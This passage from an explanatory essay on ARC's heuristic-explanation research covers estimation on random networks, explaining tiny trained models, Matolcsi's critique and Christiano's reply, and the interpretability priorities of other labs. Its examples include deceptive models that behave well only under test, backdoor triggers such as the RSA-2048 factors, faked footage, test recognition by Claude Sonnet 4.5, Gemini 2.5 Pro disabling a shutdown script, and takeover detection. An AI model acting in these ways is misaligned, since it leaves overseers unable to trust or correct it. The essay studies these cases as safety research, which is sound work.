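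ARC's answer is to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. Winer believes such monitoring is *necessary* for probes that hold up against an adversary. The approach seems reasonable for a developer who controls the whole training run, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished model can't use it. This makes ARC's plan harder to apply than interpretability methods that need only the weights.

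Winer acknowledges that ARC has no complete catalog of the kinds of structure, has no settled way to encode them, and does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He writes that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing on simple examples.

### Random networks

ARC's firmest results are for problems that have no learned parameters, and so nothing to explain. By late 2025, ARC could match sampling at estimating how often a random point satisfies a set of random linear constraints. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the methods to problems such as random logic formulas and the permanents of random matrices.

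*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

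Their method, cumulant propagation, tracks summary statistics called cumulants instead of running the network on inputs. First-order cumulants are the neurons' average values, second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the values depart from a Gaussian distribution. Starting from the input's cumulants, which are known exactly, the algorithm computes how each layer changes them, using polynomial approximations for the nonlinear steps, and discards cumulants above a chosen order K. In a wide random network the discarded terms are small, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

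Wu and colleagues proved that the best version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², while sampling takes time of order n²/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. It shows this speedup only when the required squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller. When larger errors are allowed, the proven time is the same as sampling's.

The experiments used ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative values into zero. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithms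 often do worse than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) attributes this to ARC not having seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

Rare events matter more for safety, and cumulant propagation has a larger advantage over sampling in estimating their probabilities. For events much rarer than one in 5,695, sampling 5,695 inputs gives worse estimates than guessing zero. With a similar amount of computation, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities 100 times lower than one in 5,695 with a relative error under 30%.

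This is good evidence that the matching sampling principle is a useful target. ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022, but Hilton says that trying to beat sampling led ARC to the details that made the method accurate. When Wu and colleagues removed two of those details, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

But the result doesn't test whether explanations can be found with a feasible amount of computation. A random network has no learned structure, so π can be empty and E isn't needed. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, where the inductive step is to update the estimate as training changes the network. That step is still to come and is likely to be much harder. He writes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, and the present algorithm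 would discard them. An explanation would have to indicate which ones to keep.

### Trained networks

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained case uses a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Here π lists coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes E could learn them during training. G then has to use the coefficients to compute an infinite sum. ARC made substantial progress on this narrow problem but didn't solve it. *Competing with sampling* reported that brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, and that ARC was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme cases.

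Tiny networks with every weight trained are even harder to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of models that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest model ARC describes has 10 parameters, reads two numbers, and errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC explained it by dividing the possible inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly and checking each one. This takes a handful of operations and gives almost exactly the measured error rate, while estimating that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The next model has 32 parameters and reads three numbers. ARC thinks it more or less understands that one too, after using approximate symmetries to reduce the checking. Checking region by region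 can't be extended much further, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

The third model has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far, and another tracks the largest with one particular number left out. Using the same idea, researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that gets 99% right. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, and they had no way to account for the errors in their approximations. Their partial description did not yield a competitive estimate of the model's 95.3% accuracy. ARC would regard such an estimate as "a major research breakthrough".

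GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as this 432-parameter model. The comparison is a little unfair to ARC's conjecture, because researchers studied the finished weights largely by hand, while ARC proposes using an algorithm that tracks the model during training. But ARC has no such algorithm even for the 432-parameter model, which should be easy to explain with a method meant for frontier systems.

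ARC has since invited outside help with random networks. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from June 2026, acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a task on networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with a deadline of October 17, 2026. A winning entry could strengthen the base case, but it would still involve no learned structure.

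### Christiano's odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he puts at "less than 50-50". His main reason for optimism is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way. If gradient descent can find more complex phenomena, perhaps it can explain those too.

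The history of mathematics supports the first bet more strongly than the second. Explanations have usually turned up, but finding them can take far longer than making the original discoveries, and "train and explain" allows only a constant multiple of the original effort.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, handling models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about them that sampling can't. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

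## How to choose what to explain

Even with an efficient way to find explanations, ARC would still have to decide which facts about a model need explaining. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to think ARC's plan was most likely to fail at this step. He published his objections in 2025, after leaving, and put the chance of the full plan working at about 0%. He says his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

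### Facts with no explanation inside the model

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in American political history, but an explanation of GPT-2 can't include all that history. It has to take as given that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". ARC calls this an empirical regularity, a fact that the model learned from its data and that nothing inside the model explains further.

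Matolcsi worries that researchers might treat a model's good behavior in every test as another regularity to take as given, and look no further. A model that behaves well in tests in order to gain power would have the same record. ARC's method has to look for an explanation of the good behavior while still taking "Barack Obama" as given.

Many facts are harder to sort. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory connecting the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But to find it, ARC's algorithm would have to rediscover Newton's laws, which the model never learned, and there is no limit to how much computation such discoveries might take.

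Models that use tools raise a related difficulty. If a model solves math problems by running Python code, it succeeds partly because Python works, which nobody can learn from the model's weights alone. ARC answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much about the outside world as the model "knows". Matolcsi never understood how this fitted with ARC's aim of explaining the model's actual success rather than its expectation of success.

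Explanations that appeal to goals are also risky. People explain full supermarket shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that filling shelves is their job. In a world full of agents, there is often no other short explanation. But the same kind of explanation for the SmartVault would be that the camera will show a diamond because the AI is competent and that is its goal. This is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage.

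### Spending a limited budget

In 2025, ARC planned to have an algorithm build up the explanation piece by piece, rather than draw a line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. The algorithm would have a budget set as a percentage of the model's training cost, and a scoring rule would reward it most for explaining the things that mattered most. Ideally, it would explain every part of the model's behavior that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

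Nobody had such a scoring rule. Without one, the algorithm might use its whole budget explaining gravity and never explain the deception. Matolcsi doubted that ARC could avoid this by ignoring facts about the world and explaining only the model's own thinking. The two are hard to separate. Human psychology is also full of quirks that people can't explain in themselves, and he expects AI psychology to be similar, so explaining the model's thinking could also waste the budget.

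The 2022 proposal began with a chosen behavior, which gave the search for an explanation a direction. But developers spend much of a language model's training on *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. At that stage there is no specific goal, such as protecting a diamond, to direct the search. ARC would have to explain why the model predicts text well, in a form that it could later turn into an explanation of any particular behavior. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since developers turn the model's general abilities into particular ones in much the same way, but he finds the prospect "very daunting".

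### Working backward from a catastrophe

One way to choose what to explain is to start from the outcome to avoid. ARC often assumed that it had a catastrophe detector, a program that reliably judges whether an action would be catastrophic but is too slow to check every action. A weaker, trusted model might serve as the detector if it could spend a very long time on each action. Researchers could then treat the untrusted model and the detector as one large network and ask why that network so rarely outputs "catastrophic". They would trace the answer back to the parts of the untrusted model that affect it, and explain those parts first. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no actual plan for this tracing.

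The same setup leads to low probability estimation, the task of estimating the risk of a catastrophe too rare to find by sampling. ARC could then train the model to lower the estimated risk, while an adversary looked for kinds of input that raised it.

In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi doubts that this would work for realistic models. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three together is (2/10,000)³, or about one in 125 billion. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue, and that correlation would come from the people who write prompts. ARC argues that its estimate needs to be only as good as what the model has learned about such correlations. Matolcsi finds that reasonable, but points out that a model probably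 has no information about how often it will be provoked into misbehaving, so the estimate wouldn't be much use for predicting ordinary failures.

A deceptive model could also choose a trigger that no test is likely to include. In an example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody designing tests beforehand would know them, so the chance that a test input includes them is astronomically small. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too close to zero to affect training. ARC accepts this and expects to need a more sophisticated method, though Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

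Matolcsi's biggest doubt was whether the estimates could work at all. ARC's first method for language models did worse than importance sampling, an established method that draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output. To show how much progress was still needed, Matolcsi gives the example of estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". ARC's 2026 results on rare events are much better than those available to him, but they are for random networks.

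### Christiano's 2026 reply

After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano replied to Matolcsi and changed the plan. He writes that in 2025 ARC expected to treat even some logical facts as brute regularities, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. He found this "scary" for the same reason Matolcsi did, which is that if the value of a queen needs no explanation, perhaps "the model tells the truth" doesn't either.

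ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs explaining. The rules of chess and the two programs playing it are fully specified, so nothing about their games depends on unknown facts about the world. If losing its queen makes a program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to deduce that figure more accurately than it could estimate it by playing out many games. ARC would take facts as given only when they describe data from an unknown source, such as text written by people, so it couldn't blame empirical regularities for a failure to explain a chess program.

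Christiano also thinks the budget problem largely disappears, because ARC no longer chooses π, the explanation, to suit particular questions. The single π built up during training, about as large as the model, must explain the model as a whole and help answer typical questions about it. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to pose might need up to *n* bits of extra advice. The heuristic estimator becomes a family, G_m(X | π), where *m* is the amount of computation it may use to estimate the quantity X. π omits unimportant details, which G can work out on request with a larger *m*. The approach also covers pretraining, since the algorithm no longer needs a single behavior to explain.

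For models trained on real data, ARC would learn facts about the data separately, take them as given, and deduce the model's behavior from them. It would prefer simple facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", which a tiny share of the model's parameters represents. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact about the data. ARC could likewise learn from experience that a calculator gives correct answers, then use that fact to explain why the model does well.

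The reply improves on the 2025 plan by giving a reason to treat Matolcsi's two main examples differently, without anyone having to specify the distinction by hand. The gravity example is less settled. A preference for simple facts could favor one law of gravity over a long list of falling objects, and finding that law is the difficult discovery Matolcsi warned about. Christiano acknowledges that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. He wants roughly those the model has learned, and hopes to get them by learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. ARC hasn't tested this. He feels "pretty good" about it, and would rather leave it until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. Another ARC researcher, who had first hoped to set the issue aside, conceded to Matolcsi that any realistic use in alignment would have to address it, because realistic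 models learn from real data.

Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

### From one behavior to the whole model

The reply also drops the limit that made the 2022 proposal "relatively unambitious". In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the aim as "exhaustive fine-grained understanding" of everything a model has learned, which is a whole-model goal. He admits this makes the agenda look much more ambitious, but argues that it moves the difficulty to the earlier steps and makes the rest more plausible.

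Researchers now use specific behaviors to test explanations. A good explanation of a chess program should let them estimate its chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing the games. It should also help them find positions where the program's usual assumptions fail. If the program sometimes plays badly on purpose, the estimated chance of a win should fall in those games, even though the explanation would never include a statement that the program isn't "trying".

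Christiano would use the same approach to detect an attempted takeover. Overseers would ask G how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when an attempt begins. As in the camera problem, this wouldn't catch a takeover that investigators couldn't recognize, so ARC still has to choose what to ask even though it no longer has to choose what to explain. Christiano suggests asking about a more thorough investigation, at the most revealing moment and with all AI shut down, but calls even that "far from bulletproof".

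The broader goal also depends more on the assumption that *every* computational fact has a reasonably short explanation. Matolcsi gives the Hadamard conjecture as a difficult case for this assumption. It states that for every multiple of four, a square grid of that width can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument for it and couldn't find one.

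Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, first dismissed the agenda because ARC wanted a single language for logical proof and statistical estimation. He thought these were separate subjects that sometimes appeared in the same problem, and that ARC's favorite example, the twin primes, did nothing to connect them. He decided he had been wrong after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

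He changed his mind because of the idea that when a circuit does something very surprising, the cause is usually something simple in its construction. Suppose a circuit with many inputs and five outputs never produces 00000. For a random function, that would be an almost impossible coincidence. But if the last output depends on only three of the inputs, by chance it will be 1 for all eight combinations of those inputs once in 256 tries. A complete list of such reasons would have to combine statistics like these with proofs, since some circuits behave as they do only because a theorem is true.

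Vaintrob still thinks that any sufficiently general version of the principle will fail. Some true statements have no proof, and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behavior. He advises ARC to spend less time on universal claims and more on particular systems with particular assumptions. ARC's work on wide random networks fits that advice, though its stated goal has become more general.

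### How other teams choose

While ARC was moving toward the goal of explaining whole models, two of the best-known interpretability teams were moving away from it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, a goal that still seemed far out of reach. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and picks a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that would show progress on the problem.

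Much of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, add-on networks meant to rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of recognizable features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately they reproduced the activity, but couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tests. The team had expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things nobody was looking for.

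The team's example of good work came from Anthropic. On Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) points out that this simple adjustment worked better than more complex methods.

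DeepMind's team is willing to work without interpretability. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over its task, it always complied.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, but now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence and overseers increasingly need to inspect the model's internal activity. Another is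 that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. The team's priorities still include basic research on how models think and generalize.

Some researchers still hope to explain whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In InceptionV1, an early image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense. Later design improvements made 99–100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. ARC would want more than that, since knowing what several neurons do wasn't enough to explain its 432-parameter network.

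There is no good evidence that ARC's 2022 proposal caused the changes at DeepMind or Anthropic. Both teams attribute the changes to developments in AI models, and DeepMind's team also cites its own disappointing results. The DeepMind post credits nine people with making its arguments earlier, and Christiano isn't among them. ARC's influence is easier to see in smaller projects, such as the compact proofs it funded and EleutherAI's tests of anomaly detection. Vaintrob also describes his later research as a "cousin" of heuristic arguments. That research applies renormalization, a method physicists use to simplify systems with many interacting parts, to neural networks.

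### An illustration: explaining refusals

A hypothetical project shows how much the choice of goal matters. The 2022 post doesn't give advice on planning projects, so the stopping points below come from applying each approach to the example. Suppose researchers have 1,000 prompts for a chat model. Of these, 500 ask for dangerous help, and the model refuses 480 of them. The other 500 only sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process, and the model refuses 40 of them.

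With a behavior-level goal, the researchers want to know why the model refuses the 480 dangerous requests. It might be representing the harm an answer could do, reacting to alarming words, or recognizing a safety test. A neuron that switches on just before each refusal wouldn't be enough of an explanation, because it would be consistent with all three. The project is finished when the explanation accounts for the refusals and shows which mechanism produces them. The researchers could then check whether the model refuses a new prompt for the same reason. They wouldn't need to explain how it knows chemistry or why it apologizes politely.

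Under a whole-model goal like ARC's, refusals would be one test among many. Researchers would build the explanation by following the model's entire training, without singling out refusals. They would then use it to estimate how often the model refuses prompts of this kind, and compare that estimate with one from random sampling that used the same amount of computation. A poor estimate would suggest that the explanation had left out something the model learned. Even if the estimate were good, the same explanation would also have to work for the model's translation, arithmetic and chess.

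A pragmatic team might care only about the 40 harmless requests that the model refuses. It could aim to get that number below 10 on a fresh set of prompts, without reducing refusals of dangerous requests. It would try a clearer instruction first, and could stop there if that worked. This project takes by far the least work, and for many purposes it would be enough. But the team still wouldn't know why the model refuses dangerous requests. If it refuses them because it recognizes safety tests, it could pass every check and then help a real user with a dangerous request that doesn't look like a test.
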